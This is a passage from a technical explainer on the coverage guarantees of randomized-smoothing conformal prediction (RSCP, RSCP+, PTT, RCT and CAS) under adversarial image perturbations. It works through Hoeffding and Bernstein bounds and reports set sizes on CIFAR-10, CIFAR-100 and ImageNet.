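Asymptotic validity is a claim about the algorithm people can run. For a fixed data distribution and classifier, both sampling errors shrink to zero as N grows, and the algorithm's decisions approach those of the ideal procedure. Zargarbashi and colleagues say that without a correction, RSCP's sets are "only asymptotically valid".

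The constructed example behaves accordingly. If the data stay the same and N doubles to 512, more than a tenth of the calibration scores are above 0, the threshold becomes finite, and coverage under attack rises above 99%. But a user does not know the distribution, and for any N one can move the cats and dogs far enough from the boundary to bring the failure back:

| N | Clean smoothed score | Perturbed smoothed score | Coverage under attack |
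|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.0003 | 0.0017 | 65% |
| 512 | 0.00015 | 0.00092 | 62% |
| 100,000 | 0.00000077 | 0.0000083 | 44% |

No fixed number of samples N guarantees that the uncorrected algorithm has coverage of at least 1 − α for every data distribution. The algorithm therefore lacks finite-sample validity in N, which requires this guarantee for the N the user chose.

Even the asymptotic claim requires that smoothed scores do not tie at the threshold. Suppose that every true label has a clean smoothed score of 0.99, again with a half-space score and r/σ = 0.5. On the Φ⁻¹ scale, the clean Monte Carlo scores scatter around 2.33 with standard deviation 3.7/√N, and the 90% threshold lies about 4.8/√N above 2.33. The perturbed scores scatter around 2.83 with a larger standard deviation of 6.6/√N. The standard deviations and the threshold's offset shrink at the same rate as N grows, so coverage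 under attack settles at about 77%. Real images hardly ever have identical smoothed scores, and without ties the limit is at least 1 − α.

### What each group claimed

Gendler and colleagues state that the smoothed score "cannot be evaluated explicitly" and has to be estimated, and they leave building a high-probability bound on the estimation error into the method to future work. In their experiments, increasing N beyond 256 noise vectors, or even beyond 64, barely changed the coverage or the size of the sets on any of the three data sets. This is evidence that sampling error was small in those experiments, but it does not supply the missing steps in the proof.

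Yan and colleagues, including two of the 2022 paper's four authors, Yaniv Romano and Tsui-Wei Weng, called the certificate "invalid, despite empirically working well". They object to applying the theorem about exact scores to the Monte Carlo version, not to the theorem itself. In their tests with the SmoothAdv attack, the original RSCP had coverage between 93.4% and 95.7% on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, with both base scores. They kept it as an empirical benchmark and built a corrected version for users who need a guarantee.

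Zargarbashi and colleagues also tested uncorrected sets, with 10,000 noise vectors per image, and found coverage above the target under a PGD attack. They interpret this as confirming asymptotic validity, but agree with Yan and colleagues that a valid certificate requires a correction. *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (2024), from a different line of work, likewise describes the 2024 correction as fixing a problem in the original guarantee.

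The three judgements are compatible because each concerns a different claim. There is decent evidence that uncorrected RSCP produces sets that hold up reasonably well against known attacks on ordinary photographs, but there is not yet a proof that its coverage stays at or above a stated level under every permitted perturbation.

### Why an attack test cannot fill the gap

An attack such as PGD or SmoothAdv produces one perturbed version of each image, but robust coverage also concerns the perturbations the attack did not find. Apart from chance variation in the test images, coverage measured under an attack is therefore at least as high as coverage under the worst perturbation. Measured coverage below 90% would refute the guarantee, but coverage above 90% does not show how much lower a better attack could push it. Zargarbashi and colleagues note that new attacks have easily overcome heuristic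 defences.

The margin in the measured figures does not show that the guarantee survives sampling error either. RSCP inflates its threshold for the worst base score and the worst direction, and a real network under attack usually falls short of both. The three to six percentage points of coverage above the target could easily hide a loss from sampling error, and they would shrink or vanish on data where the attack comes closer to the bound.

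In the cat-and-dog example, a gradient-based attack would miss the failure. The base score is flat on both sides of the boundary, so its gradient is zero at every noisy copy, and PGD or SmoothAdv would leave the image unchanged. Measured coverage would stay at the clean value of 93%, although a step of length σ/2 towards the boundary reduces it to 65%.

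## Adding confidence bounds to the test score

RSCP+, the corrected method of Yan and colleagues, puts confidence bounds on the two sampling errors that the 2022 proof left out. It uses the Monte Carlo score ŝ as the non-conformity score instead of the exact smoothed score. The threshold is then an ordinary quantile of computed scores, so the calibration images need no error bounds. Sampling error matters only for the true label of the test image.

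### A limit on the sampling error

The bounds come from Hoeffding's inequality. Let X_1, …, X_N be independent random numbers between 0 and 1 with the same expectation μ, and let X̄ be their average. Then for every t > 0

P( X̄ − μ ≥ t ) ≤ exp(−2Nt²),

and the same limit holds for μ − X̄. The proof uses the fact that for any λ > 0 and any X between 0 and 1, the expectation of exp(λ(X − μ)) is at most exp(λ²/8). Independence lets one multiply these limits, so the expectation of exp(λN(X̄ − μ)) is at most exp(Nλ²/8). By Markov's inequality, the probability in question is then at most exp(Nλ²/8 − λNt), and λ = 4t makes this as small as possible.

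The scores S(x + v_j, y) of the noisy copies fit these conditions, with ŝ(x, y) as their average and s̄(x, y) as their expectation. Setting the right-hand side equal to a chosen failure probability β and solving for t gives the half-width

b = √( ln(1/β) / 2N ).

The Monte Carlo score exceeds the smoothed score by more than b with probability at most β, and the same bound holds for falling below it by more than b. Yan and colleagues used β = 0.001 and N = 256, which gives b = 0.116, about 12% of the score's range from 0 to 1. Halving b requires four times as many noise vectors.

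### The theorem and the prediction set

Let x be the clean test image, y its true label, and x̃ a perturbed version with ‖x̃ − x‖₂ ≤ r. The main theorem of RSCP+ states that with probability at least 1 − 2β,

ŝ(x̃, y) − b ≤ Φ( Φ⁻¹( ŝ(x, y) + b ) + r/σ ),

where Φ⁻¹ counts as +∞ if its argument reaches 1. The proof goes from one Monte Carlo score to the other through the two exact scores:

1. At the clean image, s̄(x, y) ≤ ŝ(x, y) + b, except with probability β.
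2. Between the images, s̄(x̃, y) ≤ Φ( Φ⁻¹( s̄(x, y) ) + r/σ ), without exception. This is the Lipschitz bound.
3. At the perturbed image, ŝ(x̃, y) − b ≤ s̄(x̃, y), except with probability β.

Since Φ and Φ⁻¹ are increasing, the three inequalities can be chained. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, so the chain fails with probability at most 2β.

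When an adversary has replaced x, ŝ(x, y) is the score that the program would have obtained from the clean image with fresh noise. The program never computes this score, and the argument requires only that it be exchangeable with the calibration scores. As before, the adversary must choose x̃ without knowing the test noise.

The algorithm works on the original score scale, without converting the threshold to the Φ⁻¹ scale in advance.

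1. Compute ŝ(X_i, Y_i) for each calibration example, with N fresh noise vectors for each.
2. Take the ⌈(n+1)(1 − α + 2β)⌉-th smallest of these scores as the threshold q.
3. For a test input x̃, draw N fresh noise vectors, compute ŝ(x̃, y) for every label, and return each label with ŝ(x̃, y) ≤ Φ( Φ⁻¹(q + b) + r/σ ) + b.

The higher quantile in step 2 compensates for the chance that either confidence bound fails. By the ordinary conformal theorem, the clean Monte Carlo score of the true label is above q with probability at most α − 2β. Each Hoeffding bound fails with probability at most β. If none of these three events occurs, q can replace ŝ(x, y) in the theorem, and the true label satisfies the condition in step 3. The three probabilities sum to at most α, so the set misses the true label with probability at most α. With 5,250 calibration images, a 90% target and β = 0.001, the higher quantile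 only moves the threshold from the 4,726th smallest score to the 4,737th.

RSCP+ fixes the cat-and-dog example, in which inflating a threshold of 0 had no effect and uncorrected RSCP covered only about 65% of attacked images. RSCP+ applies Φ⁻¹ to 0.116 instead of 0, and the final cut-off is about 0.36. The true label of an attacked image has a smoothed score of 0.0017, so its Monte Carlo score practically never gets close to 0.36, while the wrong label scores almost 1. With only 256 noise vectors, the prediction set contains exactly the right label.

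### The cost of bounding every calibration score

One could instead bound the sampling error of every calibration score, which would give a threshold that is valid for the exact smoothed scores. Yan and colleagues reject this because 10,000 bounds at 99.9% confidence each would almost never all hold at once. Their arithmetic is right, but they keep each bound at 99.9% confidence when they could raise it to keep the joint confidence high.

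Suppose instead that the total failure probability stays at 0.001 and is split equally among the 10,000 scores, so each gets 10⁻⁷. The half-width at N = 256 rises from 0.116 to √(ln(10⁷)/512) = 0.177. The increase is small because the half-width depends on the square root of a logarithm. Using about 600 noise vectors per image would bring it back to 0.116. The prediction rule is the same as in RSCP+, except that 0.177 replaces 0.116 inside Φ⁻¹, and the recalibration at 1 − α + 2β is unchanged.

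Not all the bounds need to hold. If each of the 10,000 bounds keeps its original failure probability of 0.001, at most ten fail on average, and the chance that more than 30 fail is below one in a million. The threshold can then be the calibration score 30 ranks higher than the quantile requires. Even if 30 of the scores up to that rank have invalid bounds, enough valid ones remain to guarantee that the exact quantile is no larger than the new threshold plus 0.116. The 30 extra ranks amount to 0.3 percentage points of coverage, compared with 0.2 points for the recalibration in RSCP+.

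Bounding the calibration scores is therefore practical, although RSCP+ avoids the bookkeeping. Zargarbashi and colleagues do bound them, giving half of a failure budget to the calibration scores, in equal shares, and half to the labels of the test input. With the RSCP bound, they report set sizes similar to those from the RSCP+ correction. They used 10,000 noise vectors per image, which keeps the extra width small. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) also divides its budget over the calibration points and the classes. The coverage guarantee doesn't require splitting the budget among the test labels, since only the true label's bound has to hold.

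### Why the sets become trivial

The cut-off in step 3 rises three times above the calibration threshold, by b inside Φ⁻¹, by r/σ on the Φ⁻¹ scale, and by b again at the end. Take a threshold of q = 0.50 with N = 256 and r/σ = 0.5:

- Adding b gives 0.616, and Φ⁻¹(0.616) ≈ 0.295.
- Adding 0.5 gives 0.795, and Φ(0.795) ≈ 0.787.
- Adding b again gives 0.903.

With HPS, a label then needs an average probability of only about 0.10 over the noisy copies, compared with 0.31 for exact RSCP at the same threshold. At q = 0.60 the requirement drops to 0.03, compared with 0.23 for exact RSCP. At q = 0.70 the cut-off is 1.035, and because no score can exceed 1, every label enters the prediction set for every image.

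The point at which this happens can be found by asking when a label with the highest possible score, 1, gets in. That requires

q ≥ Φ( Φ⁻¹(1 − b) − r/σ ) − b.

The table gives this limit for r/σ = 0.5 and β = 0.001. The last column is for bounding all 10,000 calibration scores with a total failure probability of 0.001, as in the equal-shares calculation.

| Noise vectors N | Half-width b | All labels enter once q passes | The same, with 10,000 calibration bounds |
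|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.232 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 256 | 0.116 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| 1,024 | 0.058 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| 4,096 | 0.029 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

The low limit at N = 256 comes mainly from the two sampling allowances, not the perturbation. With no adversary (r = 0), the formula reduces to 1 − 2b, which is 0.77, so the allowances alone lower the limit by 0.23.

For scores near 1, the allowances are also much larger than the likely error. If the smoothed score is 0.9, the noisy scores have a standard deviation of at most 0.3, so an average of 256 of them has a standard deviation of at most 0.019. Hoeffding's half-width is about six times that. Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for any distribution of scores between 0 and 1, including one where half of the noisy copies score 0 and the other half score 1.

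Yan and colleagues' 2024 experiments support this. They used the same networks, coverage target and noise rule as the 2022 experiments, with β = 0.001 and N = 256. The table compares the average set sizes of RSCP+ with those of uncorrected RSCP, which they measured on attacked images.

| Data set | Uncorrected RSCP, HPS | Uncorrected RSCP, APS | RSCP+, either score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 10 |
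| CIFAR-100 | 14.3 | 16.2 | 100 |
| ImageNet | 16.6 | 51.7 | 1,000 |

With either score, RSCP+ returned every label on all three data sets, even though the plain scores had 500 more calibration images than the reshaped scores that Yan and colleagues also tested.

Yan and colleagues attribute the result to the conservativeness of RSCP, whose inflated threshold already covers more than the target on clean data, and say that guaranteed robustness makes this worse. That explains part of the result, but on CIFAR-10 the inflation by r/σ alone gave sets of about two labels, and the allowance for sampling error increased them to ten. *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* also attributes the result to this allowance, which raises the threshold and lowers the test scores.

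Using more noise vectors would help, but going from 256 to 4,096 requires sixteen times as many network evaluations for every calibration and test image and moves the limit only to 0.89. Zargarbashi and colleagues found that even with 10,000 vectors, corrected RSCP sets on CIFAR-10 grew to include almost all ten classes at large radii.

### Using the spread of the noisy scores

Hoeffding's inequality ignores how much the noisy scores vary. If a label scores between 0.97 and 0.99 on all 256 copies, their average is probably much closer to the smoothed score than 0.116. The empirical Bernstein inequality takes account of this through the sample variance V of the N scores. With probability at least 1 − β, the average exceeds its expectation by at most

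b_B = √( 2V ln(2/β) / N ) + 7 ln(2/β) / ( 3(N − 1) ).

For N = 256 and β = 0.001, this is 0.070 + 0.244 √V. It is smaller than Hoeffding's 0.116 when the standard deviation √V is below about 0.19. For more variable scores it is larger, and the half-width reaches 0.19 in the extreme case of √V = 0.5. The constant term shrinks like 1/N, faster than Hoeffding's half-width. At N = 4,096 the formula gives 0.004 + 0.061 √V, which is smaller than Hoeffding's 0.029 for standard deviations up to about 0.4.

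Yan and colleagues use b_B in place of b at the perturbed image, so a label enters if

ŝ(x̃, y) − b_B ≤ Φ( Φ⁻¹(q + b) + r/σ ).

The b inside Φ⁻¹ is still Hoeffding's half-width. It accounts for the sampling error at the clean test image x, which the program doesn't receive if an adversary has replaced it with x̃. The variance would have to be computed from noisy copies of x, since the variance around x̃ may differ. Hoeffding's half-width depends only on β and N, so it can be computed without any samples. Zargarbashi and colleagues also use Hoeffding's bound when an adversary may have altered the calibration images, because the clean calibration scores are then unavailable.

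The obstacle comes from using ŝ as the conformal score. The program could instead calibrate on the upper confidence limit U = ŝ + b_B, which it can compute for every clean calibration image. The values of U are exchangeable for the same reason as the values of ŝ, so the hypothetical U of the clean test image is at most its calibration quantile q_U with probability at least 1 − α + 2β. The smoothed score exceeds U with probability at most β, so it is at most q_U with probability at least 1 − α + β. The rest of the proof then works with q_U in place of q + b, and it doesn't need the variance at the unseen image. The gain would depend on how much the scores of calibration images near the threshold vary, and at N = 256 it would be negative for any standard deviation above 0.19.

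With Bernstein's bound at the test input, the wrong label hardest to include in the prediction set scores 1 on every noisy copy. Its scores have zero variance, so for N = 256 its allowance is 0.070, compared with 0.116 under Hoeffding's bound. For r/σ = 0.5, this raises the limit at which all labels enter the set from 0.64 to 0.72.

The Bernstein bound was not tight enough for the plain HPS score on CIFAR-10. Yan and colleagues ran RSCP+ with it at radii r of 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5 with σ = 2r, and at r = 0.125 with four values of σ between 0.125 and 1. The sets contained all ten labels in every case, while uncorrected RSCP gave between 2.0 and 5.8 labels in the same settings. At σ = 0.25 and r = 0.125, the calibration threshold must therefore have been above about 0.72. The bound made a large difference on ImageNet, but only with a base score reshaped to make the calibration threshold less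 sensitive to inflation.

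## Reshaping the score to shrink the sets

The RSCP+ guarantee holds for any base score between 0 and 1, so Yan and colleagues propose two ways to build a score that inflation harms less. Post-training transformation (PTT) applies a fixed increasing function to the scores of a trained classifier. Robust conformal training (RCT) retrains the classifier's last layer using a loss that includes the robust procedure. Both also work with uncorrected RSCP.

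### What inflation costs

Let F be the distribution function of S̃ for true labels on clean images, so that F(t) is the share of images whose true label scores at most t. Leaving aside the rounding that comes with a finite calibration set, the threshold τ is the point where F(τ) = 1 − α. Inflation moves the cut-off to τ + r/σ, and coverage on clean images exceeds the target by

F(τ + r/σ) − F(τ) ≈ F′(τ) · r/σ.

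The slope F′(τ) is the density of true-label scores at the threshold. At r/σ = 0.5, inflation adds about 5 percentage points of coverage if the density is 0.1 and 1 point if it is 0.02.

Excess coverage is only a proxy for set size. It can't exceed α, but the sets can keep growing after coverage reaches 100% because inflation also admits wrong labels. Yan and colleagues therefore also measured how much inflation enlarges the sets. With uncorrected RSCP and HPS on CIFAR-10, inflation increased the average set size for the smoothed score by 0.626 labels, from 1.482 to 2.108. After PTT, it added only 0.311 labels to a nearly unchanged 1.468.

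### Why the change must come before the averaging

Stretching the S̃ scale around τ, so that fewer scores lie within r/σ of it, does not shrink the prediction sets. If g is the strictly increasing function that does the stretching, a perturbation can raise g(S̃) from g(τ) to as much as g(τ + r/σ), so the threshold must rise to g(τ + r/σ). The test g(S̃) ≤ g(τ + r/σ) then admits the same labels as S̃ ≤ τ + r/σ. Adding only r/σ to the threshold on the stretched scale would be invalid, because the Lipschitz bound holds for S̃ and not for g(S̃).

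PTT instead applies an increasing function Q to the base score of each noisy copy, then averages the results. Q(S(x + v, y)) is also a score between 0 and 1, so its smoothed version obeys the same bound of r/σ.

Reshaping shrinks the sets by making S̃ change faster between images. S̃ changes at the full rate of 1/σ only if the base score jumps from 0 to 1 across a flat boundary. If the base score rises gradually, S̃ changes much more slowly, so many images have nearly the same S̃ and an allowance of r/σ includes a large number of them. A base score that rises steeply near the threshold spreads out their S̃ values, so the same allowance includes fewer images.

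### Ranks and a sigmoid

PTT needs a holdout set of labelled examples separate from the training and calibration sets. Yan and colleagues used 500. The transformation has two steps.

1. Replace a score s by its rank among the holdout scores, divided by 500. If 430 of the 500 holdout scores are below s, the result is about 0.86.
2. Pass this rank u through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1: Q(s) = sig( (u − (1 − α)) / T ), where sig(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

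The temperature T sets how steep the sigmoid is. With a 90% target and T = 1/400, the value used in the experiments, a score at rank 445 of 500 becomes 0.02, rank 450 becomes 0.50 and rank 455 becomes 0.98. The transformed score is therefore close to a binary indicator of whether the original score is in the top tenth.

The ranking step makes the design independent of the classifier, because the ranks of new scores from the same source are uniform between 0 and 1, apart from the steps of 1/500, whatever the distribution of the original scores. The published formula ranks against the scores of holdout images without noise, but PTT transforms the scores of noisy copies, whose distribution may differ, so their ranks are only approximately uniform.

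The density at the threshold follows from uniformity. Let U be a uniform rank and W = sig((U − (1 − α))/T) the transformed score. W is at most t exactly when U is at most 1 − α + T ln(t/(1 − t)), so

P(W ≤ t) = 1 − α + T ln( t/(1 − t) ), with slope T / ( t(1 − t) ).

This probability equals 1 − α at the threshold t = 1/2, where its slope is 4T. For T = 1/400 the slope is 0.01, compared with 1 for the uniform ranks, so T must be small.

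Yan and colleagues also call for a small T in their main text, but their appendix gives the slope of the distribution function as 1/(4T) and concludes that T should be large. The slope of the sigmoid is 1/(4T), here 100. The distribution function is the sigmoid's inverse, so its slope is 4T. The same error may explain a later remark in the appendix that set size on CIFAR-10 is insensitive to T once T is "large enough".

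The value 4T applies to the score before smoothing. Averaging over noisy copies makes the steep step more gradual, so the slope F′(τ) that determines the excess coverage falls by less. Yan and colleagues compared the distributions of S̃ on the CIFAR-10 test set and found a lower slope at the 90% point after PTT, with both HPS and APS.

The sigmoid also helps RSCP+ by putting the 90% point near the middle of the scale, away from the zone above 0.64 where the sampling allowances put every label in the set. The plain HPS threshold on CIFAR-10 lay in that zone. PTT's threshold must have been lower, since PTT gave sets of about two labels on the same data.

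### Coverage and ordinary sets under PTT

The calibration scores and the test score are still exchangeable, although they are not independent because they all depend on the same 500 holdout examples. Once the holdout set is fixed, Q is a fixed function and the usual rank argument applies. This is true for every holdout set, so it is true on average over them. Ranking against the calibration scores themselves would break the argument, because each calibration score would be in its own reference list and the test score would not.

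Without smoothing, PTT leaves the prediction sets essentially unchanged, because Q and Φ⁻¹ both preserve the order of the scores. Yan and colleagues state that the sets are identical, but this is exactly true only without ties. Ranking creates ties, since all scores between two neighbouring holdout scores get the same rank, and these ties can add labels to a set but not remove them. For example, if the threshold is 0.62 and no holdout score lies between 0.61 and 0.66, a label with a score of 0.65 enters the set because it ties with the threshold.

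Smoothing averages scores over noisy copies of the input, and an increasing function preserves the order of individual scores but not necessarily the order of their averages. Suppose label A scores 0.5 on every noisy copy, while label B scores 0.2 on 60% of the copies and 0.9 on the rest. Their averages are 0.50 and 0.48, so B looks slightly more plausible. A step function that maps scores below 0.6 to 0 and scores above it to 1 changes the averages to 0 and 0.4, so A now looks far more plausible. PTT can therefore change which labels enter a smoothed set, and the change can help or hurt.

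### An example with one input number

Yan and colleagues calculate the exact gain in a toy problem. The input x is drawn uniformly between −0.5 and 0.5, and the label is "left" if x is negative and "right" if it is positive. The classifier gives "right" the probability x + 0.5, so the HPS score of "left" is also x + 0.5. The target coverage is 90% and the adversary can move x by r = 0.01. The problem is symmetric in the two labels, so we only need to consider "left".

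Without inflation, "left" enters the set when x ≤ −0.05, which covers 90% of the left inputs. With σ = 0.1, smoothing barely changes the straight line x + 0.5 near the middle, and S̃ rises by about 2.5 per unit of x. An adversary can therefore raise S̃ by only about 0.025, but the allowance r/σ is 0.1. Inflation moves the cut-off from x = −0.05 to about −0.01, which raises clean coverage to 98%.

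The transformed score uses the limit T → 0, which turns the sigmoid into a step, and omits the ranking because the scores are already uniform. S̃ is then a straight line with slope 1/σ, the steepest the Lipschitz bound allows, so the allowance equals the largest change the adversary can cause. The cut-off moves to −0.04 and clean coverage is 92%. Under the worst attack, an input at −0.05 moves to −0.04 and keeps its true label in the prediction set, while any input further right loses it, so coverage is exactly 90%.

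| σ | Average set size, HPS | Average set size, step score | Excess clean coverage, HPS | Excess clean coverage, step score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 8 points | 2 points |
| 0.032 | 1.15 | 0.92 | 10 points | 2 points |
| 0.01 | 1.62 | 0.92 | 10 points | 2 points |

An uninflated set has 0.90 labels on average, since the inputs closest to the boundary get empty sets. The plain score gets worse as σ falls, because r/σ grows while S̃ hardly gets steeper. The step score's excess stays at 2 points, which is the share of left inputs between −0.05 and −0.04. Yan and colleagues prove that, among increasing scores with the same threshold, the step has the lowest density at that threshold. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* later used yes-or-no scores outright.

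### When the transformation backfires

The step score was optimal because the base score increased steadily along the line. In their counterexample, Yan and colleagues keep the same inputs but change the classifier below −0.5 and above 0.5, where no inputs lie but noisy copies can land. There it favours the wrong label by a tiny margin. The target coverage is 50%, and a step at a score of 0.5 turns that margin into a difference between 0 and 1.

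With r/σ = 0.01, the step score still gives smaller sets at σ = 0.1 (0.504 labels against 0.512) and at σ = 0.2 (0.511 against 0.529). At σ = 0.3, more of the noisy copies land outside the range, and the step score gives slightly larger sets (0.529 against 0.525). They consider such an increase unlikely in practice because it takes a specially designed score and a particular combination of coverage target and noise, and PTT never enlarged the sets in their main comparisons with the plain scores.

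The counterexample also leaves out ranking. Its true-label scores run from 0 to 0.5, so ranking would have put the step at their median, 0.25. Repeating the calculation at σ = 0.3 with the step there gives about 0.518 labels, fewer than the plain score gives. By σ = 0.6 the two scores give sets of about the same size. The weakness is therefore real but milder than in the published numbers. It comes from scores on noisy copies far from any natural image, so training on noisy images should also help.

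### Putting the robust procedure into the training loss

RCT builds on conformal training, a 2021 method by Stutz and colleagues. Conformal training rewards a classifier for small prediction sets that contain the true label, whereas ordinary training rewards it for putting high probability on that label. The method splits every training batch into two parts, uses one as the calibration set and the other as the test inputs, and runs the conformal procedure on them.

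Training by gradient descent requires every step to change smoothly with the network's weights, and two steps of the procedure do not. Picking the k-th smallest score involves sorting, so conformal training uses a smooth approximation of sorting to get a soft threshold τ_soft. A label is either in the set or out of it, so the method replaces this decision with a degree of membership between 0 and 1:

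c(x, y) = sig( (τ_soft − S(x, y)) / T_train ).

With T_train = 0.1, a label scoring 0.1 below the threshold has membership 0.73, and one scoring 0.3 above it has membership 0.05.

RCT replaces S with the smoothed score S̃, estimated from eight noisy copies per image, and adds r/σ to the soft threshold. The loss for one image is

1 − c(x, y_true) + λ · max( 0, Σ_y c(x, y) − κ ).

The first part of the loss penalises leaving out the true label, and the second penalises large sets. Here Σ_y c(x, y) is the soft set size and λ is a weight. With κ = 1, the second part is zero for sets of up to one label. The loss simulates RSCP's inflation by r/σ but not the sampling allowances of RSCP+.

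Stutz and colleagues found that gradients nearly vanish when training uses plain probabilities as scores, so they took logarithms. RSCP requires scores between 0 and 1, which rules out the logarithm. Yan and colleagues kept HPS and observed that Φ⁻¹ has a similar effect because it is steep near 0 and 1.

They froze the network except for its last layer, reset that layer and trained it for 150 passes through the training set. On CIFAR-10 this took about 95 minutes on two graphics cards, compared with 50 minutes for conformal training without smoothing. The coverage guarantee still holds because training uses only training images and calibration afterwards uses the ordinary hard threshold.

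In an ablation with uncorrected RSCP on CIFAR-10, conformal training shrank the sets only when it included smoothing, as RCT does. With HPS, the set size was 2.108 labels for the original network, 3.501 after conformal training without smoothing and 1.929 after RCT. With APS, the sizes were 2.751, 3.509 and 2.269, respectively.

### Set sizes in 2024

The table gives the average set sizes of RSCP+ with 256 noise vectors in the experiments where the plain scores produced sets containing every label.

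| Data set and base score | All labels | PTT | PTT and RCT | PTT with Bernstein bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, HPS | 10 | 2.294 | 2.294 | not in this comparison |
| CIFAR-10, APS | 10 | 2.685 | 2.824 | not in this comparison |
| CIFAR-100, HPS | 100 | 26.06 | 18.30 | not in this comparison |
| CIFAR-100, APS | 100 | 21.96 | 20.01 | not in this comparison |
| ImageNet, HPS | 1,000 | 1,000 | not run | 59.12 |
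| ImageNet, APS | 1,000 | 94.66 | not run | 70.87 |

PTT accounted for most of the reduction in set size. RCT made no difference on CIFAR-10 with HPS and slightly enlarged the sets with APS. It shrank the sets on CIFAR-100, especially with HPS. On ImageNet with HPS, PTT alone still returned every label, and only the Bernstein bound on the test score produced useful sets. In most runs, the reshaped threshold was therefore probably between 0.64 and 0.72, the limits for the two bounds.

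A few splits in which the method returned every label raise these averages. Yan and colleagues repeated each experiment on 50 random splits into calibration and test images, and the 59.12 on ImageNet has a standard deviation of 135.87. They attribute the large deviations to these failed splits. One failure, with sets of about 40 labels in the other 49 splits, would produce this mean and deviation. The 26.06 on CIFAR-100 has a deviation of 15.48, which fits two failures and sets of about 23 labels in the other splits. After RCT the deviation was 1.08, so part of RCT's gain on CIFAR-100 came from avoiding failures. A user who calibrates once gets either the useful sets or the full label list, with valid coverage in both cases.

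PTT also reduces the size of uncorrected RSCP's sets. With HPS under the SmoothAdv attack, they shrank from 14.30 to 10.78 labels on CIFAR-100 and from 16.64 to 8.52 on ImageNet. Measured coverage on ImageNet fell from 94.12% to 90.53%, as expected from the slope argument, and coverage stayed above the target in every case.

Larger perturbations still produced larger sets. On CIFAR-10 with HPS, PTT and the Bernstein bound, RSCP+ sets averaged 2.152 labels at r = 0.125, 3.269 at r = 0.25 and 5.559 at r = 0.5. With r fixed at 0.125, σ = 0.25 gave the smallest sets of the four noise scales tested. The sets averaged 3.341 labels at σ = 0.125 and 4.663 at σ = 1. Adding RCT changed these sizes by at most 0.15 labels and usually made them larger.

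These results reflect the methods available when they were published. In 2025, *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* reported smaller sets than competing methods that run the network about a hundred times per input.

### More noise vectors

PTT reduces the effect of the sampling allowances but does not remove them, so the sets shrink further as N grows. All the sizes below are for PTT with HPS. The ImageNet figures appear to include the Bernstein bound, since the N = 256 figure matches the earlier result.

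| Noise vectors N | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | not run | 39.95 | 1,000 |
| 256 | 2.294 | 26.06 | 59.12 |
| 512 | 2.094 | 13.60 | 19.68 |
| 1,024 | 1.954 | 12.43 | 10.34 |
| 2,048 | 1.867 | not run | not run |
| 4,096 | 1.816 | not run | not run |

For comparison, uncorrected RSCP with PTT gave 1.779, 10.78 and 8.52 labels on the three data sets at N = 256, measured on attacked images. On CIFAR-10 the correction barely enlarges the sets by N = 4,096. On ImageNet, raising N from 256 to 1,024 cut the sets to about a sixth of their size, but calibrating on 24,750 images with 1,024 copies each takes 25 million runs of the network, and every test image needs another 1,024. PTT added only about 10% to the time for computing a CIFAR-10 score, and the added time does not depend on the size of the network.

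### Dependence on the holdout set

Yan and colleagues used the same holdout set for all 50 splits, so their deviations do not show how much the results depend on that choice. *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* reports a test that redrew the holdout set for each split, with the same PTT settings, 1,024 noise vectors and smaller perturbations (r = 0.03 on CIFAR-10 and 0.02 elsewhere). The average sets had 8.4 labels on CIFAR-10, 26.4 on CIFAR-100 and 90.6 on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. The sets were reasonable on some splits and contained every label on others. If each split gave either all the labels or sets of one typical size, the published means and confidence intervals would imply that the sets contained every label on about three quarters of the splits for CIFAR-10, a fifth for CIFAR-100 and three tenths for TinyImageNet.

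The steepness of the sigmoid probably explains much of this. The 450th of 500 holdout scores estimates the 90% point of the score distribution with a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. The sigmoid climbs from 0.02 to 0.98 within 2 percentage points, so the calibration threshold can easily fall on the flat part near 1, where RSCP+ includes every label in the set. Averaging over noise makes this climb less steep, but the test used a σ of only 0.04 to 0.06, and at that scale the noisy copies of an image may all have similar scores. If smoothing had no effect, nearly half of the holdout draws would produce trivial sets.

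A larger T would widen the window but raise the density at the threshold. A larger holdout set avoids that trade-off, but it uses labelled data that could otherwise go into calibration. With 5,000 examples, the standard error would be about 0.4 points.

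## Bounding the score from its whole distribution

PTT changes the base score to suit RSCP's bound, while CAS (CDF-aware sets; Zargarbashi et al., 2024) keeps the score and tightens the bound. A CDF (cumulative distribution function) gives, for every number t, the probability that a random quantity is at most t. RSCP runs the network on N noisy copies of an image and keeps only the average score. CAS also uses the distribution of the N scores from the same network runs.

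### The worst case over all functions that fit

A program can sample the base score around a clean calibration image x, but not around every image x + δ that an adversary might make from it. Smoothing methods therefore compute the largest average around x + δ among all functions that take values between 0 and 1 and agree with the base score on the quantities measured around x. The base score is one of these functions, so its smoothed score at x + δ cannot exceed this maximum.

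With no measurements at all, h could equal 1 everywhere and the maximum would be 1. If the program knows only the smoothed score p, the problem is

maximise E[ h(x + δ + v) ] subject to E[ h(x + v) ] = p.

The Neyman–Pearson argument from RSCP's proof solves it. The best h equals 1 on a half-space at right angles to δ and 0 elsewhere, and for a perturbation of length r the maximum is

g(p) = Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ ).

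This mean bound is RSCP's inflation written on the original score scale. At r/σ = 0.5, it raises a mean score of 0.1 to 0.22, 0.5 to 0.69, and 0.9 to 0.96.

The same problem relates RSCP to the method of Cauchois and colleagues, which uses a statistical divergence to measure how far the test distribution has drifted. Zargarbashi and colleagues argue that for smoothed scores this method can at best reproduce the mean bound. It matches that bound only with a particular family of divergences that is hard to estimate, and most other divergences give a looser bound.

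### Bounding the score level by level

CAS uses a program with more constraints. It divides the score range at bin edges 0 = b_0 < b_1 < … < b_m = 1. Let F(b_j) be the probability that a noisy copy of x scores at most b_j. The function h must satisfy P( h(x + v) ≤ b_j ) = F(b_j) at every edge. The solution takes three steps.

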